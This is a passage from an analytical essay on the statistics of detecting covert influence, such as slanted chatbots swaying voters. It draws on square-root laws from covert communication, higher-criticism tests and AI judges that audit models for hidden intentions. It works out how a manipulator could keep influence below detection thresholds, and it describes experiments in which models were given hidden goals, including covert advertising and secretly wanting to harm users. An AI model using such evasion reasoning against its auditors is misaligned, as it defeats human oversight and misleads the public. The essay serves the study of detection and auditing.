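Comparing places that the influence reached with places it didn't removes the common shock, as long as it affects both groups equally. Only the local variation remains, though it now comes from both groups, so each group needs about 9.3 × (*s*/*d*)² contests:

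| Shift to detect | Independent contests | Correlation of 0.25, no comparison group | Correlation of 0.25, exposed against unexposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 4 | 20 | 6 in each group |
| 2 points | 14 | impossible | 21 in each group |
| 1 point | 56 | impossible | 84 in each group |
| 0.5 points | 223 | impossible | 334 in each group |
| 0.1 points | 5,565 | impossible | 8,347 in each group |

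The last column assumes that the swing would have been the same in both groups. If different reactions to the news typically make the two swings differ by 0.3 points, in an unpredictable direction, the smallest detectable shift becomes 2.49 × 0.3, or about 0.75 points. The half-point shift is then undetectable again.

It also assumes that one group is unexposed, which is unrealistic for a popular chatbot. Suppose 60% of voters use the chatbot in one group of districts and 40% in the other, and it moves each user by one point. The country shifts by about half a point, but the two groups differ by only 0.2 points. Detecting that difference would take nearly 2,100 districts in each group.

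### What chatbots achieve in experiments

The effects of chatbots measured in the laboratory are well above most of these limits. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with a model that was trying to persuade them. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In one experiment, the leading models of the time moved agreement with a statement by roughly 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale.

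Lin and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots on voters before real elections. Particle.news' *Peer-Reviewed Studies Find AI Chatbots Sway Voters More Than Campaign Ads* reports that their American experiment had about 2,300 participants and that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four times as much as a typical advert does. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger.

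These effects fade, and the best evidence of how much comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They found that the AI was more persuasive than every group of people they tested, including champion debaters. When they questioned 2,782 participants again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The 2025 experiments had found that 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. A survey taken the day after a conversation might therefore find an effect several times larger than the one left on election day.

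Effects on opinion are also a poor guide to effects on behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), a short conversation made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition with their own name and email address. But the models and instructions that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. A chatbot could therefore increase turnout among one side's supporters without changing opinions enough for a survey to detect.

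An effect size measured on one subject is hard to apply to another. Akbulut and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Pro with slanted information cards, so their results show how much a manipulative chatbot adds to the effect of one-sided reading. On public policy, the model was better than the cards at changing beliefs and at getting people to agree to sign a petition, but not significantly better at getting them to donate money. On health, when the model had a covert goal but no instruction to use manipulative tactics, it was worse than the cards at strengthening a belief that people already leaned toward.

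### Why effects shrink or spread outside the laboratory

The main reason to expect smaller effects outside these experiments is that few people will talk to the chatbot. Participants in the experiments were paid to do so. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, had an AI assistant text voters it had identified as undecided. More than 1.1 million people received a message and just over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Another company says its bots get replies from 5 to 10% of people, and that 10 to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts, according to WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. At those rates, at most 2% of the people it contacts have a long conversation.

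Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many votes the Wisconsin texts changed, but the effect could be small even under a generous assumption. If everyone who replied became 12 percentage points more likely to vote for Taylor, she would have gained about 1,200 votes, which is 0.11 points averaged over everyone who got a text.

Even a very large experiment would probably have missed this. Suppose the group had withheld its texts from a random half of the 1.1 million. Each person's vote is either for Taylor or not, so it has a standard deviation of about 50 points. With 550,000 people in each half, the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect would be about 0.24 points, more than twice the guess. Because ballots are secret, the group would also have had to ask people how they voted, and far fewer than 550,000 would have answered.

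People who go to a chatbot with their own questions are a larger audience. Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* cites surveys in which 10 to 15% of Americans said they used chatbots to learn about elections. If 15% of voters each had one conversation with a slanted model and their opinions moved 12.9 points, average opinion would shift by nearly 2 points. If only the 1.9 points that lasted for months remained, the shift would be about 0.3 points. Detecting a 0.3-point shift would take roughly 1,000 contests in each group, even if the comparison group were completely unexposed. The effect on votes would probably be smaller still, since someone whose agreement rises from 30 to 42 out of 100 may well vote the same way.

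Covert influence may also have to be gentler than the persuasion in these experiments, where the models could argue without restraint. Part of the AI's advantage over human experts came from writing more, with an average of 294 words per reply against the debaters' 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points, to about the level of debaters who had practised against it. A bot that sends short texts is similarly limited. Suspicion would also weaken the effect, as *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found.

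Simply informing people may not change their votes. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters a chatbot based on the official guide to the November 2024 referendums. It improved their ability to answer detailed questions, but had no clear effect on which way they voted or on whether they said they had voted. The chatbot wasn't designed to persuade anyone, so the result is weak evidence of how a slanted one would affect votes.

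On the other hand, a popular chatbot could repeat the same slant in conversation after conversation, whereas most of these experiments measured the effect of one or a few conversations. People also pass on what they hear, which adds to the total effect.

### Thirty-five cents in seventy-five dollars

Companies have much better data on their adverts than anyone has on covert influence, and they still struggle to measure the effect. In *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2013) analysed 25 experiments in which large American retailers and financial firms showed online adverts to randomly chosen people and could link the adverts to individual purchases.

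In their typical campaign, an advert costs 14 cents per person and has to raise sales by 35 cents per person to earn a 25% return. That is a sizeable increase of 5% on average sales of $7 per person over the period. But most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot, so the standard deviation of sales is $75, and the advert explains about 0.0005% of the variation.

With 2 million people, half of them shown the advert, the experiment would detect the effect about 95% of the time. With 200,000 people, it would detect it just over a quarter of the time. The published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), reports that the typical experiment's confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide, so a company could hardly tell whether it had made or lost money.

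Without random assignment, small effects are much harder to detect. Suppose an advert costs half a cent to show and each extra customer brings in $30 of profit. The advert breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000. If the company shows it to people who were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy than those who don't see it, that difference is 600 times as large as the effect. Statistical adjustments would have to remove almost all of the difference before the true effect became visible. A study comparing the votes of a chatbot's users with those of other people would face the same difficulty. Measuring the slant in the model's answers is easier, because an investigator can collect as many answers as they need.

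### Sixty-one million Facebook users

The best example of researchers detecting a tiny political effect is *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012), a Facebook experiment run on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections. About 60 million users saw a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who had already clicked a button saying they had voted. Another 611,044 saw the reminder without the pictures, and 613,096 saw nothing. The researchers then matched 6.3 million users to public records of who had voted.

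The reminder with pictures raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.17. By the formula above, an experiment with that standard error can reliably detect effects of about 0.42 points, slightly larger than the effect found here. The estimate was imprecise because the control group contained only 1% of users. Splitting the matched users evenly would have reduced the standard error to about 0.04.

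The effect was even harder to detect when the experiment was repeated in the 2012 presidential election. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) matched 15 million users to voting records. Turnout was 74.08% among people assigned to receive the messages and 73.91% among those assigned to receive none. That difference of 0.17 percentage points could have been chance (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.40). Adjusting for whether each person had voted in 2010 reduced the noise and gave an estimate of 0.24 points, with an interval of 0.03 to 0.44. Good records of past behaviour can therefore make it possible to detect an effect that would otherwise be missed.

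The 2010 message also influenced people who never saw it. Bond and colleagues estimate that it brought about 60,000 people to the polls directly and another 280,000 through their close friends. A simple comparison of users who did and didn't get the message would have missed most of this, because nearly everyone in both groups had friends who got it.

Those 340,000 votes were about 0.14% of the voting-age population. National turnout rose by 0.6 points between the 2006 and 2010 elections, and nobody could have found Facebook's share of that rise in the turnout figures. Detecting it required a randomly chosen control group, which only Facebook could create. Yet far fewer votes decided the 2000 presidential election, which George W. Bush won by carrying Florida by 537 votes.

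### What the study of Russia's Twitter campaign rules out

The study that found no detectable effect of Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign had far fewer people and no random assignment. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) followed 1,496 American Twitter users from April 2016 until after the presidential election. The researchers collected the posts from every account these people followed, identified those from the Russian campaign, and checked whether people with more of these posts in their feeds changed their minds more.

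They estimated that the exposure had moved these users' vote choice 0.18 percentage points away from Donald Trump, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points toward him. If the method is sound, the study rules out a net shift toward Trump of more than about 0.8 points among Twitter users.

That excludes a large effect but not a smaller one that could still matter. About 21% of American adults used Twitter. If they made up the same share of voters, and a net 0.78% of them switched from Hillary Clinton to Trump, the national margin would have moved by about 0.3 points, since each switch subtracts a vote from one candidate and adds one to the other. Trump won Michigan by about 0.2 points. He would still have needed other states, and the best estimate is in the opposite direction, but the interval alone doesn't exclude a decisive effect in a state that close.

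The width of the interval implies a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the study could reliably detect only shifts of about 1.5 points or more. Eady and colleagues cite research in which campaign adverts changed votes by around 0.7 points. Their own study would have detected an effect of that size only about a third of the time.

The limits on changes of opinion are looser. The study rules out effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations for 17 of 18 measures of people's views and of how polarised they thought the candidates were. If the standard deviation was 25 points on the 100-point scale, an effect of up to 5 points could have gone undetected.

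These intervals account for chance but not for other differences between people who saw many Russian posts and people who saw few. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many of these posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. Comparing each person's views with their earlier ones helps, but it can't show how strong Republicans' views would have changed during the campaign without the posts.

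The campaign's audience and volume are better reasons than the intervals to doubt that it had a large effect. Most of its posts went to people who already favoured Trump. In the last month before the election, the average user's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Covert influence through a widely used chatbot might avoid both limits, because it could reach undecided voters in private conversations that contain no competing messages.

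## How much influence could a careful manipulator hide?

Examiners never know exactly what data would look like without manipulation, and a small uncertainty in that baseline can let a manipulator hide a great deal of influence. If examiners did know the baseline exactly, a manipulator could hide only a little, even by spreading it thinly. But a little may be enough, because a few hundred votes can settle a nearly tied election.

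The best theory of this kind of hiding comes from research on covert communication, which is about how much a sender can transmit over a noisy channel before a watcher notices that anyone is transmitting. It applies to elections or public opinion only by analogy, because it is about bits of a message that a receiver has to decode, and a manipulator has no message or receiver. But an examiner looking for hidden influence has much the same problem as the watcher, who has to detect a faint signal in noise.

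### The square-root law

The forecaster's test for a constant shift also shows how much a manipulator can hide. If the manipulator adds *d* to the result on each of *n* occasions, and ordinary variation has a standard deviation of *s*, the strength of the evidence is

signal = *d*√*n* / *s*.

The forecaster needed a signal of about 2.5 for 80% power at a false-positive rate of 5%. At the same false-positive rate, a signal of 0.5 would be detected only about 13% of the time. A manipulator who accepts that risk must keep *d* at or below 0.5 × *s*/√*n*. The total hidden influence is therefore at most 0.5 × *s* × √*n*, so a manipulator with a hundred times as many occasions can hide only ten times as much influence.

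For example, suppose each contest has 10,000 voters and predictions typically miss by 3 percentage points, or 300 votes. Over 100 contests, the manipulator can hide 15 votes per contest, or 1,500 in total. Over 10,000 contests, the manipulator can hide 1.5 votes per contest, or 15,000 in total. The total is ten times larger, but it falls from 0.15% to 0.015% as a share of all voters.

In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (2012), Bash, Goeckel and Towsley proved a law of this form for radio. A sender who uses a noisy channel *n* times can hide a message whose length grows with √*n*. If the sender tries to hide a longer one, either the watcher becomes certain to notice or the receiver can't reliably decode it. Below the limit, the watcher's false-positive rate and miss rate add up to almost 100%, which is barely better than guessing.

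Bouette, Luzzi and Wang (2024), in *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels*, extended the law from noise that follows a bell curve to many other kinds of noise. They also found one kind in which a sender can hide nothing. Its values are all equally likely within fixed limits and never fall outside them, so a single value beyond the limits proves that someone is transmitting.

Better information gives the watcher only limited help. In *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026) assumed the watcher had everything that anyone could physically obtain about timing, calibration and other transmissions. The hidden message still grew with √*n*. The watcher's knowledge only reduced the noise left after subtracting everything predictable. In the election example, halving the typical miss to 150 votes would halve the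 hidden total.

Ahmadi and colleagues also found that if the noise is twice as strong at one time as at another, a sender should put four times as much hidden signal at the noisier time. By the same reasoning, a manipulator should push hardest where results are least predictable.

### When the baseline is uncertain

The square-root law fails if the examiner isn't sure what the honest average is. Suppose the examiner can't rule out an honest average up to *b* higher than the true one. A shift of up to *b* on every occasion then looks honest, so the hidden total can reach *n* × *b*. If *b* is 50 votes (half a percentage point), the manipulator can hide up to 5,000 votes over 100 contests and 500,000 over 10,000. The second figure is more than 30 times what the square-root law allows.

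Collecting more data doesn't solve this, because an error in the baseline doesn't average out. *SNR Walls for Signal Detection* (Tandra and Sahai, 2008) describes the same limit for radio receivers. Small errors in the model of the noise create a minimum signal strength, called an SNR wall, below which a detector can't reliably find a signal no matter how long it collects data.

The manipulator can't count on being able to add the full 50 votes per contest undetected, though, because the honest average may already be near the top of the range the examiner considers plausible. If the honest average is equally likely to be anywhere in a range 50 votes wide, and the examiner raises the alarm at any average above that range, a shift of 25 votes per contest triggers the alarm half the time. A shift of 5 votes triggers it one time in ten. But 5 votes in each of 10,000 contests is 50,000 votes,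 still more than three times the square-root limit. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (2016) found the same trade-off for radio. A sender can keep transmitting at a steady rate with a low risk of detection, but the rate falls to zero as the acceptable risk does.

Quiet periods can restore the law, because a watcher who can listen while nobody is transmitting can measure the noise and use it as a baseline, as Sobers, Bash and colleagues explain in *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016). They then added a jammer, a device that transmits noise, and varied its strength at random from one time slot to the next. Quiet slots no longer showed how strong the noise was during a transmission, so the sender could again hide an amount proportional to *n*, even from the best possible detector. The jammer needed no information about when the sender was transmitting,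 or whether there was a sender at all.

Political news may have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Past elections show how large national swings tend to be, but not what this year's swing would have been without manipulation. The closest available baseline is data from before chatbots, but it goes out of date, as the baselines for scientific writing have.

A sender can also exceed the law's limit by replacing part of the noise instead of adding to it. Bash, Goeckel and colleagues note in *Hiding Information in Noise* (2015) that someone with a complete statistical model of ordinary images can hide an amount of information in images proportional to *n*. The altered images have the same statistics as ordinary ones, so a detector cannot tell them apart.

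A chatbot could do something similar. Suppose its answers are honest, and half mention candidate A first while the other half mention candidate B first. If it gave the A-first answers to undecided voters and the B-first answers to people who had already made up their minds, the overall split would still be 50–50, so an examiner who only counted answers would find nothing. Comparing the answers given to undecided and decided voters would easily reveal the pattern, but the examiner would need to know who had received which answer.

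### A few strong acts among many events

Instead of spreading influence thinly, a manipulator can act rarely and strongly, which is easier to hide if the examiner doesn't know when or where to look. *Covert Communication Gains from Adversary's Ignorance of Transmission Time* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2014) analyzes a sender who transmits in only one of *T* time slots, each allowing *n* uses of the channel. The watcher has to check every slot, and the more slots there are, the more extreme the largest reading produced by chance tends to be. The watcher must therefore raise the threshold to avoid false alarms, which increases the amount the sender can hide from the order of √*n* to √(*n* log *T*). For example, an examiner who checks one period at a 5% false-positive rate needs a result 1.6 standard deviations above the baseline, but one who checks 1,000 periods at the same overall rate needs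 about 3.9.

Suppose a manipulator shifts 63 of a million events by 2.35 standard deviations each. Adding up all the events gives a signal of only 0.15 standard deviations, which is too small to detect. Examining the events one by one doesn't work either, because about 9,400 unmanipulated events would deviate by at least 2.35 standard deviations in the same direction by chance.

Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, developed a test for this situation from an idea of the statistician John Tukey. In Tukey's story, a young researcher runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a colleague points out that luck alone would produce 12.5. The test, called higher criticism, makes the same comparison at many levels:

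1. Calculate a p-value for every event, with honest data as the baseline.
2. Choose a cut-off α, and find the share of events with p-values below it. If all the events are honest, this share should be about α.
3. Divide the excess by its usual chance variation, which gives √*n* × (share − α) / √(α(1 − α)).
4. Repeat for every cut-off up to some limit, and keep the largest result. Raise the alarm if it is larger than honest data would normally produce.

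The test can show that someone touched some of the events without showing which ones.

Donoho and Jin also describe the point at which detection becomes possible. Let the manipulator touch a fraction *n*^(−β) of the events and shift each by √(2*r* ln *n*) standard deviations. A larger β means rarer acts, and a larger *r* means stronger ones. Reliable detection is possible if *r* is above a boundary ρ(β), and impossible by any method if *r* is below it:

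- ρ(β) = β − ½, if β is between ½ and ¾
- ρ(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))², if β is between ¾ and 1

Above the boundary, higher criticism works even if the examiner doesn't know β or *r*. In the second range, the acts are so rare and strong that looking only at the most extreme event also works.

For 63 events in a million, β is 0.7, so the boundary is at *r* = 0.2. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, and √(2 × 0.2 × 13.8) is 2.35. Each of the 63 events must therefore stand out by roughly 2.35 standard deviations before anyone could detect the manipulation. The same calculation for other numbers gives:

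| Events touched in a million | β | Boundary for *r* | Shift per event, in standard deviations | Total shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 251 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 1.66 | 417 |
| 63 | 0.7 | 0.20 | 2.35 | 148 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 0.31 | 2.91 | 47 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 3.59 | 14 |

A manipulator who spread the influence evenly over all million events, with a signal of 0.5, could hide a total of 500. Concentrating it on fewer events therefore lowers the total but allows a much larger effect on each one. Varying the size of the acts may not help the manipulator hide. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2018) extended the theory to effects of different sizes, and in one natural version the largest effects determine whether detection is possible.

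The boundary is exact only as the number of events grows without limit, and a million events are too few to rely on it. For shifts of 2.35 standard deviations, Donoho and Jin's theory implies that the best place to look is twice as far out, at 4.7. Chance would put about 1.3 of a million unmanipulated events beyond that point, and the manipulation would add only 0.6, far too few for a reliable alarm. If the shifts were 3.5 standard deviations, five or six events would lie beyond 4.9, where chance alone would put about 0.5, and the alarm would be fairly reliable.

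The test works well in easier cases. In a simulation in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015), about 1,000 of a million events were shifted by 2 standard deviations. The test's scores were clearly higher than for data with no shifted events.

An uncertain baseline is a problem for this test too. If the examiner underestimates ordinary variation by 5%, about 3.8 honest events will lie beyond the 4.7 mark instead of 1.3. That error adds about four times as many extreme events as the 63 manipulated events do. Donoho and Jin warn of such gaps between theory and real data in genetics, where researchers often estimate the baseline from the data they are testing. An examiner could do the same, but widespread manipulation would then become part of the baseline.

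### Nearly tied outcomes

George W. Bush would have lost his 537-vote lead in Florida in 2000 if 269 of the state's roughly six million voters had switched from him to Al Gore, about four in each of its 67 counties. If predictions of a candidate's statewide vote typically miss by one percentage point, or about 60,000 votes, no test on the totals could detect a change of 269.

But nobody could have known beforehand that the margin would be so small. A forecast that is off by 60,000 votes for one candidate is off by about 120,000 on the margin. With that much uncertainty, a manipulator who added 538 votes for one side in a state that looked tied would change the winner only about once in 560 elections. To have a good chance of changing the result, the manipulator would have to move many more votes.

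Even so, a manipulator can gain a lot in a close contest with little risk of detection. Suppose a manipulator shifts the margin by half of its typical miss, which in Florida would be 60,000 votes, or 30,000 people changing sides. In a contest that looks tied, this raises the favoured side's chance of winning from 50% to 69%. The signal is 0.5, so a test with a 5% false-positive rate would detect the shift only 13% of the time. The same shift is equally detectable where the favoured side is expected to lose by twice the typical miss, but there it raises the chance of winning only from about 2% to 7%.

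Repetition makes detection more likely. If the manipulator did the same in 16 tied contests, the favored side would gain about three extra wins on average. But the signal would rise to 2, and an examiner who knew which contests to add up would have a 64% chance of detecting it.

Someone who alters vote counts doesn't have to guess the margin, because they can wait until the count shows how many more votes are needed, as somebody may have done for the party A Just Russia in 2026. Doing this repeatedly risks producing an excess of narrow wins, but doing it once does not.

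### What could go wrong for the manipulator

All these limits assume that the manipulator knows how much influence is safe, which requires a good estimate of the noise the examiner faces. Yu, Wei and Luo (2020) point out in *Total Variation Distance Based Performance Analysis of Covert Communication over AWGN Channels* that a sender who doesn't know a minimum for the watcher's noise can't safely hide even an amount that grows with √*n*. Ker (2010) says in *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* that someone hiding messages in files can leave no trace if they know the baseline perfectly. The square-root law applies when they know it imperfectly and the detector knows it perfectly. In politics both sides know the baseline imperfectly, so the theory doesn't show who has the advantage.

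A manipulator who knows the examiner's method can also hide more. *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography* (Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2025) cites experiments on hiding messages across collections of up to 16,000 real images. When the sender and the examiner used the same detector, the hidden amount grew roughly as *n*^0.85, where *n* is the number of images. A hundred times as many images would therefore hide about 50 times as much, compared with ten times under the square-root law. This is probably because the detector hardly reacted to changes in some images, and the sender put most of the message in those.

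When Dworetzky and Fridrich gave the two sides different detectors, the hidden amount generally grew more slowly, whichever side had the better one. An examiner could therefore benefit from keeping the detection method secret, even if it isn't particularly good.

A manipulator must also stop before repeated small effects become detectable. Adding 15 votes per contest gives a signal of 0.5 after 100 contests, but 2.5 after 2,500, when a test would have 80% power. An operator can tell a network of accounts to post less as the evidence builds up. A slant trained into a model that people have already downloaded would be harder to weaken. Examiners can also keep old data and retest them years later with a better baseline, so the manipulator has to hide from future methods too.

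Having many examiners helps only if they have different data. Suppose 20 examiners have independent data, each with a signal of 0.5, and each uses a 5% false-positive rate. The chance that at least one raises an alarm is 93%, but it would be 64% with no manipulation. If they combined their data into one test, the signal would rise to 2.2 and the power to 72%, while the false-positive rate would stay at 5%. If all 20 analysed the same election returns, combining their results would add nothing.

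People can also reveal a scheme that no test would detect. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about it has a 1% chance of exposing it in any year. The chance of exposure within five years is then 92% if 50 people know and 14% if three do. AI may therefore help a manipulator most by reducing the number of people who need to know.

AI systems sometimes make revealing mistakes, such as the ChatGPT refusals that exposed the fox8 bots. If each action has the same small chance of such a mistake, the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of actions, *n*. The influence a manipulator can hide from an examiner with a good baseline grows only with √*n*. An operation a hundred times larger could therefore hide ten times as much influence, but it would be expected to make a hundred times as many revealing mistakes.

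## What does an alarm mean if such influence is rare?

If covert influence is rare, most alarms will be false, even if the test looks accurate. Combining thousands of weak signals can help, but only if examiners know the test's false-positive rate very precisely.

Suppose an auditor collects 10,000 answers from a chatbot, and 1% of them are manipulative. The auditor's test has a power of 80% and a false-positive rate of 19%. It will flag about 80 of the 100 manipulative answers and 1,881 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 80 of those 1,961 flags are right, so the precision is about 4%. For any prevalence π,

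precision = power × π / (power × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π)).

This is Bayes' rule, which is easier to use with odds. Before the test, the odds that an answer is manipulative are 1 to 99. A flag multiplies them by the power divided by the false-positive rate, which is 80/19, or about 4.2. The odds become 4.2 to 99, which is again a probability of about 4%.

### Ten kinds of hidden intention

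The 80% and 19% are GPT-4.1's real error rates in the study by Srivastav and colleagues, who defined ten categories of hidden intentions: deliberate vagueness, false claims of expertise, refusal of harmless questions, invented consensus, insecure code, hidden advertising, political manipulation, flattery of the user's existing beliefs, emotional pressure, and disinformation.

They instructed two small open models to show each intention only on certain topics, so they knew which answers should show it. One version promoted Mercedes whenever the question was about cars, and another refused to discuss pizza. Half of the 4,000 prompts triggered the behaviour. Three people checked a tenth of the answers, and in every category their majority verdict matched the intended label at least 87.5% of the time.

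Ten language models then acted as judges, and the researchers later added GPT-5.4. In the easier setting, the judge knew which intention to look for. In the harder one, which is closer to a real audit, it had to say whether an answer contained any manipulation at all. The last two columns below apply Bayes' rule to the error rates:

| Judge | Misses | False flags | Precision at 1% prevalence | Precision at 0.1% |
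|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, category named | 12% | 10% | 8% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4.1, no category named | 20% | 19% | 4% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4, no category named | 27% | 10% | 7% | 0.7% |
| o3, no category named | 52% | 3% | 14% | 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 4, no category named | 2% | 66% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

The newer GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1 but missed more. The reasoning models o3 and Claude Opus 4, which work through a problem before answering, erred in opposite directions. Giving GPT-4.1 all ten definitions at once cut its misses to 9% but raised its false alarms to 29%.

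Real manipulation would probably be harder to find, because the intentions in this study were overt and each appeared within a single answer. Some of the false flags may be correct, since an answer could contain an intention other than the one the researchers planted, and a judge that noticed it would get no credit. The clean answers also came from a specially built set of prompts, so the false-positive rate on everyday conversations could be quite different.

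When such influence is rare, a judge needs a very low false-positive rate for its flags to be reliable. For half of its flags to be right at 1% prevalence, a judge that catches 80% of real cases would need a false-positive rate of about 0.8%. At 0.1% prevalence, it would need a rate of 0.08%. Srivastav and colleagues suggest that the difficulty is fundamental, but their results don't really establish that, since stronger models than GPT-5.4 have come out since.

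### Judging thousands of answers together

An auditor who only wants to know whether a model is manipulative doesn't need to know which flags are right. If none of the model's answers are manipulative, GPT-4.1 will flag 19% of them. If 1% are, it will flag

0.01 × 80% + 0.99 × 19% = 19.6%.

A test with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power would need about 26,000 answers to detect this rise of 0.61 percentage points, by the formula for the number of contests. An auditor could collect that many from a public chatbot quite cheaply.

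The auditor can also turn the flag rate into a population-level estimate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula, named after Rogan and Gladen, which amounts to

prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (power − false-positive rate).

Here the estimate is 0.61 / 61, or 1%. The same calculation gave the share of AI-assisted abstracts from the word "these", and it is just as sensitive to the baseline here. If the actual false-positive rate is 19.6% rather than 19%, the estimate falls to almost zero, and if it is 18.4%, the estimate roughly doubles.

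So the auditor must know the false-positive rate to well within 0.6 points. The roughly 2,000 clean answers in the study by Srivastav and colleagues are too few, because they leave a standard error of about 0.9 points. Even with more answers, the auditor would still have to be sure that they were clean and resembled the answers under test in every way that affects the judge.

A change in conversation topics alone can raise the flag rate as much as rare manipulation would. GPT-4.1's false-positive rate ranged from 1.5% in the tests for vagueness to 33.5% in the tests for flattery of existing beliefs. If conversations like those in the flattery tests grew from 10% to 12% of the total, replacing conversations like those in the vagueness tests, the flag rate would rise by 0.64 percentage points. That is slightly more than it would rise if 1% of all answers were made manipulative.

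Sending two models the same questions would keep the topics equal, but a judge's error rates may differ between the models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI judges mark two models' answers to biology questions. One judge's power minus its false-positive rate was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Correcting both models' results with error rates measured on only one of them could make the worse model look better, with high apparent confidence.

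A judge's error rate can also depend on the earlier conversation. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) had three models check correct solutions to mathematical problems. The models' false-alarm rates were 2.8 to 11.5 points lower when the conversation already contained an audit and repair of another solution than when it contained an unrelated exchange of similar length. Even the smallest change is more than four times the 0.61 points the auditor is looking for.

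Epidemiologists had the same problem in April 2020, when 50 of 3,330 people (1.5%) tested positive for Covid-19 antibodies in a survey in Santa Clara County, California. The test had wrongly flagged 2 of 401 blood samples known to have no antibodies, which suggests a false-positive rate of 0.5%. But with so few samples, the true rate could easily have been 1.5%, enough to produce all 50 positives. Toulis (2020), in *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests*, concluded that surveys like this one were compatible with any prevalence from 0% to 2%.

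Pooling does work where people can check the judge. Pinterest has used AI judges for more than a year to estimate the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). Experts compare the judges' decisions with a written policy. Because errors push the estimate of a rare violation upward, the company treats a sudden rise as suspect until someone checks it. An auditor looking for covert influence has no such experts, because a slanted answer may look reasonable to anyone who reads it.

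### Naming the suspected aim

An auditor with a specific suspicion can do better. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, gave a small model a secret desire to harm the user but told it to act helpfully, then removed every answer that looked at all suspicious. The test used a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. It worked like this:

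1. Calculate how probable the base model finds an answer after a description of an assistant that secretly wants to harm the user.
2. Do the same with a neutral description.
3. Take the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities.
4. Add up these logarithms over 30 answers.

Adding the logarithms of ratios is equivalent to multiplying the ratios, so this method applies the odds form of Bayes' rule 30 times. The total was higher for the secretly harmful model than for an ordinary one 94% of the time. When GPT-4.1 was asked to judge which model had written the answers, the figure was 48%, no better than guessing.

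This is impressive because the individual answers contained nothing a reader could object to. But Amram had to describe the suspected aim in advance, and all 30 answers came from a model that had it. If a model followed a hidden aim in only 1% of its answers and left no trace in the rest, about three-quarters of batches of 30 would contain no trace.

### A thousand indicators at once

Examiners who don't know what to look for may test everything they can measure, such as prices, polls, petitions and the wording of news reports. If they test 1,000 independent indicators each week at a false-positive rate of 5%, they will get about 50 false alarms a week, or 2,600 a year.

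Suppose 10 of the 1,000 indicators really show covert influence, and each test has 80% power. The examiners can expect 8 real alarms and about 50 false ones, so 86% of the alarms are false. *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* warns against confusing that share with the 5% of tests that would raise an alarm if there were nothing to find.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. An indicator then needs a p-value below 0.00005 to raise an alarm, and the chance of even one false alarm in a round is at most 5%. But the power of each test falls from 80% to about 8%, so the examiners would probably find at most one of the 10 real effects. Holm's version, which is slightly less strict, applies the same limit to the smallest p-value, divides the 5% by 999 for the next smallest, and so on until a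 p-value is above its limit.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of alarms that are false. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 indicators have p-values below 0.001. Chance would produce about one, so roughly one in 20 of these alarms is false, and the procedure flags all 20. In general, it finds the largest *i* for which the *i*-th smallest p-value is at most *i* × 0.05 / 1,000, and flags the indicators with the *i* smallest p-values.

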